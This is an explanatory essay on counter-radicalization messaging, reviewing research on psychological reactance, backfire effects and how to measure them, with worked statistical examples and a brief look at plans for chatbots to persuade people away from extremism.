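# Reactance and backfire in counter-radicalization messaging, and what they mean for AI persuaders

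## What counter-radicalization messaging is and whom it tries to reach

Counter-radicalization messaging is the effort to talk people out of extremism or keep them from taking it up. Governments, charities, technology companies and former extremists have tried it through videos, paid advertisements, replies on social media and private conversation. Some of them now want to try chatbots.

Most people who see a counter-radicalization message were never going to join an extremist movement. The message is meant for the few who might, and they may react differently from everyone else. Suppose a video makes a thousand ordinary viewers slightly less tolerant of political violence, while ten sympathizers take it as an insult and become more committed. The average across all viewers would show a modest success. Researchers call the sympathizers' reaction backfire, meaning an outcome worse than if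 no message had been sent. Senders need to know how often this happens and how to detect it.

### Belief and conduct

*A public health approach to understanding and preventing violent radicalization* defines radicalization as a social and psychological process in which someone grows more committed to an extremist political or religious ideology. Extremism is harder to define. Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020), in *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, treat it as a belief system far from a society's centre, typically one that strongly favours one's own group and is hostile to outsiders. They say it becomes violent extremism when believers see violence against the outsiders as the way to reach their goal.

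Governments tend to define extremism by what people do. The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) covers promoting or advancing an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance, with the aim of destroying other people's rights, overturning liberal democracy, or creating conditions that allow others to do so. The same guidance says the law protects simply holding a belief, whatever it is. So much of counter-radicalization messaging addresses people who have done nothing unlawful.

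Griffith University's *When does someone radicalise and deradicalise?* (2020) distinguishes deradicalization, in which a person's extremist beliefs change, from disengagement, in which the person stops acting on them. Either can happen without the other. A man who leaves a neo-Nazi group because his partner is expecting a child, but still thinks the group was right, has disengaged without deradicalizing. Messages work mainly on belief, while the public mostly cares about conduct, and the two are only loosely connected. *Countering Terrorist Narratives*, a 2017 study for the European Parliament by Reed, Ingram and Whittaker, cites research showing that many people with extreme beliefs never become terrorists, and that many terrorists never radicalized in the usual sense.

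### Kinds of message

For years, people in the field called nearly all of this work "counter-narrative". In 2013, Briggs and Feve's *Review of Programs to Counter Narratives of Violent Extremism* proposed dividing it by purpose into three types. Government strategic communications explain what a government is doing and correct false reports about it. Alternative narratives promote positive values, such as tolerance or democracy, without challenging extremists' claims. Counter-narratives challenge those claims directly, using ideology, logic, fact or humour.

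Two campaigns from October 2015 show the difference between counter-narratives and alternative narratives. ExitUSA, a programme that helps people leave white supremacist groups, released a counter-narrative video in which former extremists recite the "truths" they used to believe and then reveal them as lies. Average Mohamed, a series of animations for young Somali Americans, included a film about how a viewer can belong to both Islam and the West, which is closer to an alternative narrative. The organizers called both counter-narratives because their definition covered positive alternatives as well as attacks. This broad definition matters for any study of backfire because it groups the ExitUSA video, which directly contradicts a committed believer's views, with the Average Mohamed film, which mostly doesn't.

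Counterspeech is a direct reply to a hateful or extremist post, meant to make its author or its readers think again. The US State Department's Digital Outreach Team, which started in 2006, replied to people on mainstream websites under the department's name. Briggs and Feve report that it had about 20 staff, most of them writing in Arabic, Urdu or Somali, and recorded 17,000 engagements in total. Many of its replies were also factual corrections. A correction replaces a false statement with a true one and need not dispute anything else. Someone who learns that a photograph of a ruined mosque shows earthquake damage, not an air strike, can accept the correction and still support the movement that circulated the photograph.

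One-to-one programmes differ from all of these because the speaker gets to know the listener. *Non‐criminal justice interventions for countering cognitive and behavioural radicalisation* lists several forms for young people, including mentoring, case management tailored to each client's needs, and dialogue with people outside the client's extremist circle. Such programmes often add psychological care or practical help, so when a client changes, it is hard to say how much the arguments contributed. The same problem arises when people cite these programmes as evidence for what a chatbot could do.

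### Three audiences

Prevention specialists sort their work by audience, using terms from public health. Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, describes three levels. Primary prevention is for everyone, or for whole communities, before any signs of radicalization appear. Secondary prevention is for people at risk, who show early signs of radicalization or have traits that make it more likely. Tertiary prevention is for people already involved, and aims to get them out.

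The people at risk are the hardest to find because they are few, nobody keeps a list of them, and many would object to being listed as at risk. Campaigners have mostly relied on the targeting tools that social media companies sell to advertisers. *The Impact of Counter-Narratives* (Silverman, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) includes a sample of the interests and keywords that ExitUSA used to choose its American audience. Among them are Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and the Ku Klux Klan, but also the film *American History X*, affirmative action and the Alabama Crimson Tide, a university's sports teams. The list for Average Mohamed, an openly preventive campaign, included "Islamic State", "Quran", "Hijab" and "Human Rights". These criteria will reach some people at risk, but also many football fans and ordinary Muslims.

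Some programmes had even less evidence of whom they had reached. *Do Counter-Narrative Programs Slow Terrorist Recruiting?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2016) examines Peer 2 Peer, which funded university students to design campaigns against extremism. One student campaign, "Let's Talk Jihad", collected 5,000 likes within a month, and more than 70,000 people interacted with its material. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that any of these people were vulnerable to recruitment. Briggs and Feve also warn that a message will usually reach people it doesn't suit, with consequences the sender may be unable to foresee.

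### What campaigns count

Views and clicks became the usual measure of success partly because platforms supply them automatically. Brookings' *Do counter-narratives actually reduce violent extremism?* adds political reasons: messaging campaigns are concrete and short-term, let officials be seen to act, and keep attention on the extremists' behaviour rather than the government's. ICSVE, a research centre that makes videos with defectors from the Islamic State, reported a reach of 1,048,133 and about 604,000 video views for one pair of Facebook campaigns, but these figures don't measure what viewers thought afterwards.

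Silverman and colleagues evaluated ExitUSA, Average Mohamed and an anti-Taliban campaign in Pakistan on awareness (who saw the material), engagement (likes, shares, comments) and impact. The three campaigns drew 378,694 video views and more than 20,000 engagements. To assess impact, they read the comments, looked for sustained exchanges and counted people who asked for help. Eight people wrote to ExitUSA asking for help in "getting away from hate".

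Those eight are the best evidence in the study, since they were clearly the right audience and they acted. But the study had no way to count people the videos had pushed in the other direction. Its section on impact covers antagonistic exchanges as well as constructive ones, and an angry neo-Nazi who comes back to argue five times adds to the engagement total, so backfire can be mistaken for success. One2One, in which former extremists sent private Facebook messages to apparent sympathizers, had a similar weakness because it counted any conversation of more than five messages as successful engagement.

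In April 2018, the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, found that an Arabic-language video about the Islamic State, which the US State Department had uploaded in 2013, had 141,821 views and 82 comments. Nearly all of the comments contained pro-Islamic State rhetoric. They show that the video reached some hostile viewers, but they don't prove that it backfired, because the commenters may have supported the group before watching. The opinions of the viewers who didn't comment are unknown.

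Programmes for people already involved in extremism know exactly who their clients are, but Maiberg reports that only about half of practitioners use standardized tools or set criteria to assess clients' progress. Maiberg also warns that well-meant interventions can do more harm than good. A programme without such assessments would struggle to detect that harm.

### From the Islamic State to private conversations

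Governments were late to start counter-radicalization messaging. In 2008, a United Nations working group asked states what they were doing about terrorist use of the internet. Of the 34 that replied, 12 had a programme to combat violent extremism online or counter its ideology. Britain had set up a specialist communications unit in 2007. The United States followed in 2010 with the Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications, which took over the Digital Outreach Team.

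The rise of the Islamic State, whose online propaganda was skilled and prolific, turned counter-radicalization messaging from a small specialism into an international industry. In December 2013 the American centre launched "Think Again Turn Away", an English-language campaign that argued with Islamic State militants online. According to Reed and colleagues, critics said it gave the militants an audience they would not otherwise have had. France released a video telling would-be recruits, "You'll find hell on earth and you'll die alone, far from home." Jigsaw, a Google sister company, and the counter-extremism firm Moonshot CVE used a less confrontational approach, the Redirect Method, which steered people who searched for jihadist material towards videos that countered it. In March 2016 President Obama replaced the American centre with the Global Engagement Center, which worked mainly through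 local partners whom audiences were more likely to believe.

In 2019 a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies commit to eliminating terrorist content online. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). The stated worry then was that terrorists would use AI as a weapon.

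Since then attention has moved to what happens inside an ordinary conversation. Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation, in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), argues that radicalization in private exchanges with AI meets fewer of the checks that exist on public platforms. The foundation has tested 11 chatbots on conversations in which a user looks for extremist information or airs a grievance, work that its adviser Mackenzie Rice describes in an interview with Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

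There are also plans to have chatbots do the persuading. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that AI developers use to refer users in crisis to helplines, is developing a tool for users who show signs of violent extremism, as Reuters reported in *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referral to human services. In April 2026 the company was testing the technology and had set no release date. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, said the design of any follow-up, including possible alerts to the authorities, would take into account the risk of escalating a user's behaviour.

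The video campaigns struggled to find people at risk, but with a chatbot like this, those people start the conversation. Taylor says that people in distress often tell a machine things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. If the chatbot's replies did harm, they would mostly harm the people it was built to help, and no bystander would be there to see it.

### How to read an experiment

To find out whether a message helps or harms, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. The standard method is to randomly assign some people to get the message and others to a control group, which gets nothing or something irrelevant. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

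In an invented trial with 2,000 people, half watch a counter-narrative and half watch a cooking video. Everyone then rates their support for political violence from 0 to 100. The control group averages 30 and the counter-narrative group 28, a difference of 2 points in the hoped-for direction. To judge the size of that difference, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so 0.1 is very small.

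A different sample of 2,000 people would have produced a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that 95 out of 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. Here the margin is 1.96 × 20 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 1.75 points, so the interval runs from a fall of about 3.8 points to a fall of about 0.2. Because the interval excludes zero, the researchers would report that the message worked.

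Now suppose that 50 people in each group were already drawn to an extremist movement, and that the message raised support among them by 6 points. Everyone else's support fell by about 2.4 points, so the overall average still fell by 2. With only 50 sympathizers in each group and the same spread of scores, the interval for them runs from a fall of about 1.8 points to a rise of about 13.8. Because this interval includes zero, the researchers could not tell the harm from no effect, and they would miss it entirely if they never looked at the sympathizers separately.

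Few randomized trials involve the people that counter-radicalization messaging tries to reach. Gielen (2017), in *Countering Violent Extremism*, found 73 studies relevant to evaluating programmes against violent extremism. Of these, 14 tried to measure effects on the people concerned, and none used random assignment. Carthy and colleagues also included experiments on related attitudes, such as hostility towards another group. They found 12 randomized trials among 19 studies, but the participants were mainly university and school students.

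The outcome researchers measure matters as much as the audience they study. Not everyone with a favourable attitude to violence ("violence is sometimes justified") intends to take part in it, and not everyone with that intention acts. A message can therefore change attitudes without changing the amount of violence. Carthy and colleagues found some change in attitudes, but the evidence on intentions to act violently was sparse and discouraging. Violent behaviour is even harder to study because it is so rare. If one person in 10,000 went on to commit violence, the 2,000 people in the invented trial would most likely include no one who did.

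## Psychological reactance: how a message provokes resistance

When a counter-narrative leaves a sympathizer more committed to the cause, the usual explanation is psychological reactance, the anger and inner counter-arguing that arise when people feel a message threatens their freedom to think or act as they choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. Most of the evidence for it comes from studies of messages about drinking, smoking and other health habits.

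### Brehm's four steps

The theory starts with a freedom that people believe they have. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that freedoms include attitudes and emotions as well as actions. The freedom to think what one likes about immigration therefore counts. A message can threaten a freedom, and so provoke reactance, only if people know they have that freedom and feel able to use it.

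Next, something threatens or removes the freedom. A law that bans a group removes the freedom to join it openly, while a video urging viewers to stay away only threatens that freedom. Even kindness can be a threat. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of feeling pressured to return a favour.

The threat arouses reactance, which Brehm understood as a motivation to get the freedom back. People can restore it directly by doing the forbidden thing or refusing the recommended one. Engs and Hanson reported, for example, that when the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21, students who were now too young to drink legally drank more. People can also restore a freedom indirectly, by liking the forbidden option more, watching friends enjoy it, denying that it is dangerous or attacking whoever sent the message. A man who resents a US State Department video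 against the Islamic State might look for the group's propaganda, or just post an abusive comment about the department. Arguing back in one's head also reasserts the freedom to disagree, though researchers now usually count this as part of reactance itself.

Sometimes people fail to restore a restricted freedom and give up, which feels more like defeat than anger. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) cites research in which people reacted more strongly just before a restriction took effect than afterwards, when resisting had become pointless.

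### What makes reactance stronger

Brehm expected reactance to grow with the importance of the threatened freedom. He also expected more reactance when nothing else could meet the same need, though Rosenberg and colleagues report that few researchers have tested this second prediction. If he was right, a man whose only friends belong to an extremist group should react more strongly to a message against the group than a man with other friends.

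People react more strongly to severe threats to their freedom, and to messages that are obviously trying to persuade them. In the standard experiment, one group reads a message in freedom-threatening language ("you must", "it is impossible to deny") and another reads the same advice in softer words ("perhaps", "maybe"). One study compared an anti-drug advertisement that said "Only complete idiots would do drugs" with one that said "It's your health, your body, your brain". The softer version left adolescents with lower intentions to use cannabis.

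The listener's state beforehand matters too. In *The reactive spiral* (2024), 130 participants did either a writing task designed to arouse reactance or a harmless one, and then read about an unrelated new restriction. When the restriction was severe, those who had done the provoking task reported more anger, a greater sense of threat and more negative attitudes to the restriction. The two groups did not differ significantly in their intentions to complain to the university's president. One small experiment can't establish much, but this one suggests that someone who has just had an account suspended might react worse to a counter-narrative than one would expect from its wording alone.

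Uncertainty may weaken reactance to a controlling message. Rosenberg and Siegel found that such a message provoked the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who had felt uncertain, controlling and supportive messages produced similar reactions.

### Measuring anger and counter-arguing

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. Researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, and according to Reynolds-Tylus they too often cited it to explain why a persuasive message had failed. This made the theory hard to test, because the failure it was meant to explain was also the evidence for it.

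In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of reactance: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both as separate processes with separate effects on persuasion, or both so intertwined that their effects can't be separated. The last account fitted the data best in experiments on flossing and student drinking. Rains reached the same conclusion in 2013 after pooling 20 studies with 4,942 participants.

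Researchers measure anger by asking people to rate, from 0 to 4, how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel. They measure negative thoughts by asking people to write down whatever went through their minds while reading. Coders divide these notes into single thoughts, remove those that only express feeling or are irrelevant to the message, and sort the rest into supportive, neutral and negative. The score is the number of negative thoughts.

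Neither score shows why the person reacted. Bad grammar or an ugly font can annoy readers without threatening their freedom. Researchers therefore also ask whether readers felt threatened, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", and check that this feeling accompanies the anger and negative thoughts.

The measure has other weaknesses. Coders must guess whether a response such as "Is this claim true?" expresses hostility or curiosity. Rains found a correlation of only .31 between anger and negative thoughts (1 would be perfect), which is low for two halves of a single state. Schumpe and Leander add that researchers still largely assume the motivation at the centre of Brehm's theory, a drive to regain freedom, because they usually ask people only about their feelings and thoughts.

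Some researchers have used brain scans to study reactance without relying only on what people report. *Neural Bases of Psychological Reactance* describes an experiment with 37 people who ate unhealthily. Messages beginning "You must" provoked more reported anger and counter-arguing than messages beginning "It would be a good idea to", along with more activity in brain areas that the researchers associate with those reactions. An earlier scanning study of 18 people found more activity in areas involved in working out what others are thinking when participants faced threats to their freedom than when they faced situations that were merely annoying. This hints that reactance involves more than anger, but both samples are small.

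### A passing state and a lasting trait

So far reactance has meant a temporary state that a particular message arouses. Psychologists also use the word for a trait, a lasting tendency to see threats to one's freedom and resist them. They usually measure the trait with a questionnaire about how people generally react to rules, advice and pressure. The version of the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* has 11 statements, including "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" and "I find contradicting others stimulating".

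Trait reactance only sometimes predicts state reactance, so senders can't reliably use it to work out in advance whom a message will anger. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which describing COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory, rather than voluntary, provoked more reactance only among people who scored high on the trait. But Dillard and Shen found that high scorers were especially sensitive to forceful language about flossing but not about binge drinking. Quick and Stephenson found a stronger link between threat and reactance among high scorers for sunscreen but not for exercise. Some psychologists doubt that the trait scales measure anything more than a general tendency towards negative feelings. A high score is a reason for caution, but it doesn't replace measuring how someone responds to the actual message.

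### How much persuasion reactance costs

The best estimates come from meta-analyses. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2026) pooled 146 results from 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Freedom-threatening language correlated at .20 with reactance overall, .21 with anger and .17 with negative thoughts. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of .20 means that the group averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. Whether a message stressed the gains from following advice or the losses from ignoring it made no significant difference to reactance (a correlation of −.02). Persuasion correlated at −.23 with anger and −.18 with negative thoughts.

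Multiplying the two links (.20 × −.23) gives a rough estimate of −.046 for the effect of forceful language on persuasion through reactance. That is a gap of about 0.09 standard deviations between a forceful message and a gentle one. If support for political violence is measured from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the forceful message would leave support just under 2 points higher than the gentle one would.

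This product is only rough, because the .20 covers anger and negative thoughts together, while the −.23 covers anger alone. Using anger's own figure of .21 for the first link hardly changes the result. The route through negative thoughts gives .17 × −.18, or about −.03, but adding that to the anger figure would count some of the effect twice, because angry people also tend to have negative thoughts.

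A bigger problem is that researchers randomly assign a message's wording but not the reader's anger. Someone who loves drinking may be both angrier at an anti-drinking message and less persuaded by it, whatever the wording. That would make anger seem to reduce persuasion more than it does. The product also leaves out other effects of forceful language. For instance, forceful language tends to be clearer, which may offset some of the lost persuasion.

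*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of personal health messages, with 10,658 participants, to test whether forceful wording makes people feel threatened, which leads to reactance and makes the message less persuasive. It found broad support for this chain. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and lower persuasion was consistent but fairly weak. The number of threatening features in a message didn't predict how strongly people reacted, so a text with six commands doesn't necessarily provoke a stronger reaction than one with two.

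Results also varied widely between studies, and the average loss of 0.09 standard deviations may not be spread evenly across readers. If only one reader in ten reacted, those readers would lose an average of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The meta-analyses don't show that reactance is this concentrated, but an average can't rule it out.

### Less persuasion is not reversal

*Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's news release about Li and Shi's work, says forceful language drives "audiences to do the exact opposite of what is requested". The correlations don't show that. Suppose support for political violence averages 30 among people who see no message, 26 among those who see a gentle one, and 28 among those who see a forceful one. Reactance may have halved the forceful message's effect, but the message still lowered support. It would have backfired only if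 its readers had averaged above 30.

Most reactance experiments compare a forceful message with a gentle one, so they can show that the forceful message persuaded less, but not whether it was worse than no message. In Bensley and Wu's 1991 experiment, which researchers often cite as a case of reversal, students drank more after forceful anti-drinking messages than after gentle ones. That difference alone doesn't show whether the forceful messages made students drink more than they would have with no message.

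Some experiments do find reversal. Bessarabova (2010) included control groups and found that a highly threatening message moved attitudes and intentions in the opposite direction to the one intended. Zhao and Fink (2021), in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, tested 458 people and found that a message that fit their views persuaded them, while one at odds with their views moved their beliefs further from its position. Reactance accounted for the reversal. This study is closer to the situation of a sympathizer who disagrees with a counter-narrative before watching it.

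### Cases that strain the theory

Some messages cause anger without giving any orders, so removing "must" from a script doesn't guarantee that the audience will feel free. In an online experiment with 955 people, *Pushing Reactance Theory* (2025) found that even indirect requests for advice felt like a threat to the would-be adviser's freedom when the adviser thought the person asking could have controlled the problem. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) tested images in environmental appeals in two experiments. A low camera angle, contrasting images and angry faces each increased the sense of threat and reduced persuasion. Political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version.

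Reactance theory can account for these findings because it defines a threat by what the listener perceives. But this definition also makes the theory easy to apply too broadly. If any attempt at persuasion can count as a threat, any angry response can count as reactance. The theory explains an angry response only when researchers measure perceived threat separately from anger and find that the two occurred together.

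A reader who is merely unconvinced can look reactant. Suppose a sympathizer reads that an extremist group has killed mostly civilians and thinks, "Those figures are five years old." Coders would record a negative thought, but the reader is objecting to the evidence. *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, a dissertation that used messages about the legal drinking age, separated counter-arguments from other negative thoughts. Weak arguments produced counter-arguments, while a sense of threat produced negative thoughts that refuted nothing (an invented example is a complaint about being told what to think). Weak arguments led to a reversal of belief only through counter-arguments. A message can therefore backfire because it is unconvincing, and softer wording would not fix that.

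*The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* (Allen, Levine and Kim, 2017) found that insults and poor arguments produce the same intertwined anger and negative thoughts as threats to freedom. The insult reversed people's attitudes, whereas the threat to freedom and the poor argument only led them to resist. "Only complete idiots would do drugs" is both bossy and insulting, so if it fails, the insult may be the reason. A counter-narrative that treats a movement's supporters as fools may fail for the same reason.

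Some viewers reject the speaker but not the claim. A young man might call the US government a hypocrite and still accept that the Islamic State murders Muslims. In Brehm's theory, attacking the speaker is one way to restore a freedom, so posting an abusive comment may end the viewer's reactance without changing his opinion of the group. Or he may have despised the government for years, in which case the message didn't cause his hostility. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to ask viewers about the speaker and the claim separately, and to ask about the speaker both before and after the message.

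What the anger is about also matters. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) pooled 55 results from experiments that tried to make people angry, excluding anger that was a by-product of the message. On average, this anger had no significant effect on attitudes or intentions and slightly increased the behaviour that the message recommended. It helped more when it concerned the message's subject and the arguments were strong. A former neo-Nazi who describes being lied to by recruiters may want viewers to be angry at the recruiters. A rise in anger after such a video could mean that it worked, if viewers are angry at the recruiters and not at the video.

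### From flossing to extremism

Ma and colleagues studied only messages about personal health, and Reynolds-Tylus notes that most reactance research has relied on adolescents and university students. Brehm expected reactance to grow with the importance of the threatened freedom. Political and religious convictions usually matter more to people than health habits do, so health studies may underestimate how strongly extremists react.

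Extremists may instead show less reactance, or at least a different kind of resistance. Most people who don't floss agree that they should, so they may object mainly to a message's tone. A committed extremist disputes what a counter-radicalization message says and would probably reject it however politely it was worded. Some extremists may also see their cause as a duty rather than a choice. Brehm's theory applies to freedoms that people think they have, so it is unclear whether someone who feels bound to fight would experience a plea to stop as a threat to a freedom.

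According to a Hong Kong Baptist University release, Li and Shi found that text-only messages provoked more reactance than richer formats such as video, and that messages about repeated behavior also provoked more. Counterspeech and chatbots usually use text.

Schumpe and Leander describe a pilot study in which researchers stressed the negative consequences of people's own harmful behaviour. Loosely committed people became less willing to engage in the behaviour, while highly committed people became more willing. Schumpe and Leander suggest that the more a behaviour damages a person's other goals, the more strongly that person may associate it with the goal it serves, which can make the behaviour seem more effective. On this account, telling a committed recruit that he will lose his family and his future if he joins could make joining look like a more powerful way to serve the cause, even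 if the message never tells him what to do.

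## Backfire, and the failures that are mistaken for it

In Schumpe and Leander's pilot study, highly committed people became more willing to engage in a harmful behaviour after researchers stressed its downsides. Whether the message backfired depends on how willing they would have been if the researchers had said nothing, so the right comparison is with similar people who got no message, rather than with their own earlier answers.

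The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose sympathizers rate their support for violence at 40 out of 100 in March and then watch a counter-narrative video. An air strike then kills civilians in a country they care about, and in April they rate their support at 46. If support among similar people who didn't see the video rose from 40 to 50, the video helped, even though its viewers became more supportive of violence. Now suppose there was a ceasefire instead of an air strike, and support fell from 40 to 35 among people who didn't see the video but only to 38 among viewers. In that case the video backfired, although support fell in both groups.

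Evaluators also need to say which outcome they mean, because a message can improve one outcome while worsening another. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos that warn people about manipulation techniques. It reports some small adverse effects that depended on context, including lower confidence in spotting manipulation and more willingness to share certain manipulative posts.

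### Failures that look like backfire

A null effect is a failure, but it isn't evidence of harm. It isn't evidence of safety either if the sample was small.

A smaller benefit in one group is also easy to mistake for backfire. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, the article that made the term "backfire effect" famous, separated the two with an equation for belief in a false claim:

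Belief = β0 + β1 × Correction + β2 × Ideology + β3 × Correction × Ideology + β4 × Knowledge

Correction is 1 for people who read a correction and 0 for everyone else, so the correction changes a person's belief by β1 + β3 × Ideology. Suppose ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), and β1 is −0.5. If β3 is 0.1, the correction lowers belief by 0.8 among the most liberal people and by 0.2 among the most conservative, so it works on both groups. If β3 is 0.2, it raises belief by 0.1 among the most conservative (−0.5 + 0.2 × 3), which is backfire. β3 is above zero in both cases, so showing that the two groups respond differently isn't enough to establish backfire.

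Some corrections work at first, but their effect fades. Belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but had returned to its old level by 2012 (Nyhan, 2021, *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*). Someone who saw only the 2012 figure might conclude that doubters had rejected the evidence, when some of them had accepted it for a while.

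People can also accept a fact but still resent whoever supplied it. Nyhan describes studies in which people corrected their factual beliefs but then questioned the credibility of the information, or interpreted it to suit their politics. A minority of survey respondents give answers they don't believe, to show support for their side or to annoy the researchers.

The last failure mistaken for backfire is what psychologists call the continued-influence effect, in which people keep relying on a falsehood after it has been corrected. Imagine a false rumour that police burned down a mosque. Hostility to the police averages 30 out of 100 among people who never hear the rumour, 42 among those who hear only the rumour, and 36 among those who hear the rumour and then a correction. The correction has undone half the increase in hostility. It would have backfired only if the corrected group had averaged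 above 42.

*Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes the standard experiment as comparing a corrected group with people who never saw the falsehood. Here, the corrected group would score 36 and the other group 30, which would show that the rumour still had some influence. But without a third group that heard the rumour and no correction, the experiment couldn't show whether the correction helped.

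The baseline is different for people who would never have heard the rumour without the correction. Their hostility would have averaged 30, so a correction that introduces them to the rumour and leaves their average at 36 has backfired.

### The worldview and familiarity versions

Psychologists have proposed two main ways for a correction to backfire. In the worldview version, a correction challenges something people care about, so they think of arguments against it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue back hard enough may end up with more reasons for their belief than before. This resembles reactance, but people are reacting to the content of the correction, which need not threaten their freedom.

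In the familiarity version, the correction does harm by repeating the false claim. People tend to judge statements they have encountered before as more likely to be true, which is called the illusory truth effect. Someone who reads "The vaccine does not alter your DNA" may later remember the link between vaccines and DNA but forget the "not".

A writer worried about familiarity backfire would avoid repeating the claim, while one worried about worldview backfire might repeat it but look for evidence or a speaker the audience could accept.

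### How an average can hide individual harm

Suppose a randomized trial finds that 20% of people endorse violence without a message and 15% endorse it with the message. The message reduced endorsement by 5 percentage points, but it may still have harmed some people.

Let *a* be the percentage who would endorse violence either way, *h* the percentage the message helped (they would endorse violence only without it), and *m* the percentage it harmed (they would endorse violence only with it). Everyone else would reject violence either way. Then:

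a + h = 20

a + m = 15

Subtracting gives h − m = 5, so the trial shows only that the share of people the message helped was 5 percentage points larger than the share it harmed. The message could have harmed nobody and helped 5% (if *a* is 15), harmed 15% and helped 20% (if *a* is 0), or anything in between. A bigger trial wouldn't narrow this range, because researchers can't observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the message.

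The upper end is far-fetched, because the message would have to dissuade everyone who would otherwise have endorsed violence, while leading 15% of people to endorse it who otherwise wouldn't have. But the two percentages alone don't rule out harm to 3% or 5% of people.

Looking at subgroups can narrow the range. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people are sympathizers, and that 6 of them endorse violence without the message and 8 with it. Among the other 90, the number falls from 14 to 7. The totals are still 20 and 15. But the message must have harmed at least 2 sympathizers, and it can't have harmed more than 4, because only 4 would have rejected violence without it. It harmed at most 7 of the others, because only 7 of them endorse violence with it. The message therefore harmed between 2% and 11% of people. The lower limit matters most, because it proves that the message harmed someone even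 though it helped on average.

### How noise imitates backfire

Some researchers survey people before and after a message and count those whose scores went up. This count can be large even if nobody's views have changed, because people don't answer the same question in exactly the same way twice.

On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of .8, 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people and 20% is noise. The total variance is 20², or 400, so the noise variance is 80. A change score contains the noise from both surveys, which gives a noise variance of 160 and a standard deviation of about 12.6. If the noise follows a bell curve and nobody's true score changes, about 21% of people will still rise by more than 10 points, and another 21% will fall by more than 10. With a reliability of .5, the figure is 31% in each direction.

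Noise can hide harm too. If the average score is 30, people who score 70 on the first survey will average about 62 on the next (30 + .8 × 40), because some of them scored high by chance. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose a programme shows only these high scorers a message that raises their true support by 5 points. They will average 67 on the second survey, and the programme will report a fall of 3.

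*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of the backfire in studies of corrections could be noise. Participants recruited online in the United States rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, and some participants then read corrections. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again. The researchers counted a rise of two points or more in someone's belief in a corrected claim as backfire.

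In their first experiment, with 388 people, this happened in about 13% of cases. But among people who saw no corrections, belief rose by as much in about 24% of cases. Someone who looked only at the corrected group would have mistaken its rises in belief for backfire. People weren't randomly assigned to groups in the first experiment, but they were in a second one, with 532 people, which had similar results.

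The share of corrected people who showed these rises ranged from about 3% to 34%, depending on the claim. The rises tended to be more common for claims that people rated less consistently when nobody corrected them. The correlation between this consistency, or reliability, and a claim's backfire rate was −.61 in one experiment and −.73 in the other. Low reliability may come from a poor question, or from people having no settled view. Few Americans can have felt strongly about one of the claims, that Marmite, a British yeast spread, consists mainly of meat.

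The Marmite claim was also the only one to show a statistically significant sign of backfire, in one of the two experiments. The result was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for the number of claims they had tested. If corrections had no effect, 42 comparisons (21 claims in two experiments) would produce about one such result by chance.

These results are good evidence against backfire on average, but they don't rule out harm to individuals. By the same reasoning as in the violence example, up to 13% of the first experiment's ratings could have risen because of the correction.

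### The effect that became famous

Nyhan and Reifler ran their experiments in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Students read a mock news article in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some versions included a correction. The best-known experiment was about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Among conservatives who read only the Bush administration's claims, 34% thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed such weapons before the invasion. Among those who also read a refutation, 64% believed Iraq had them, according to a newspaper report that Nyhan quotes in *Corrections research in Washington Post*.

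The comparison group saw no correction, so the result met the definition of backfire. But Nyhan later counted backfire in only two of the five experiments (the original article's count is four experiments). The article's conclusion was that corrections can sometimes increase false beliefs in the group most likely to hold them. Readers and journalists often took it to mean that corrections in general are counterproductive.

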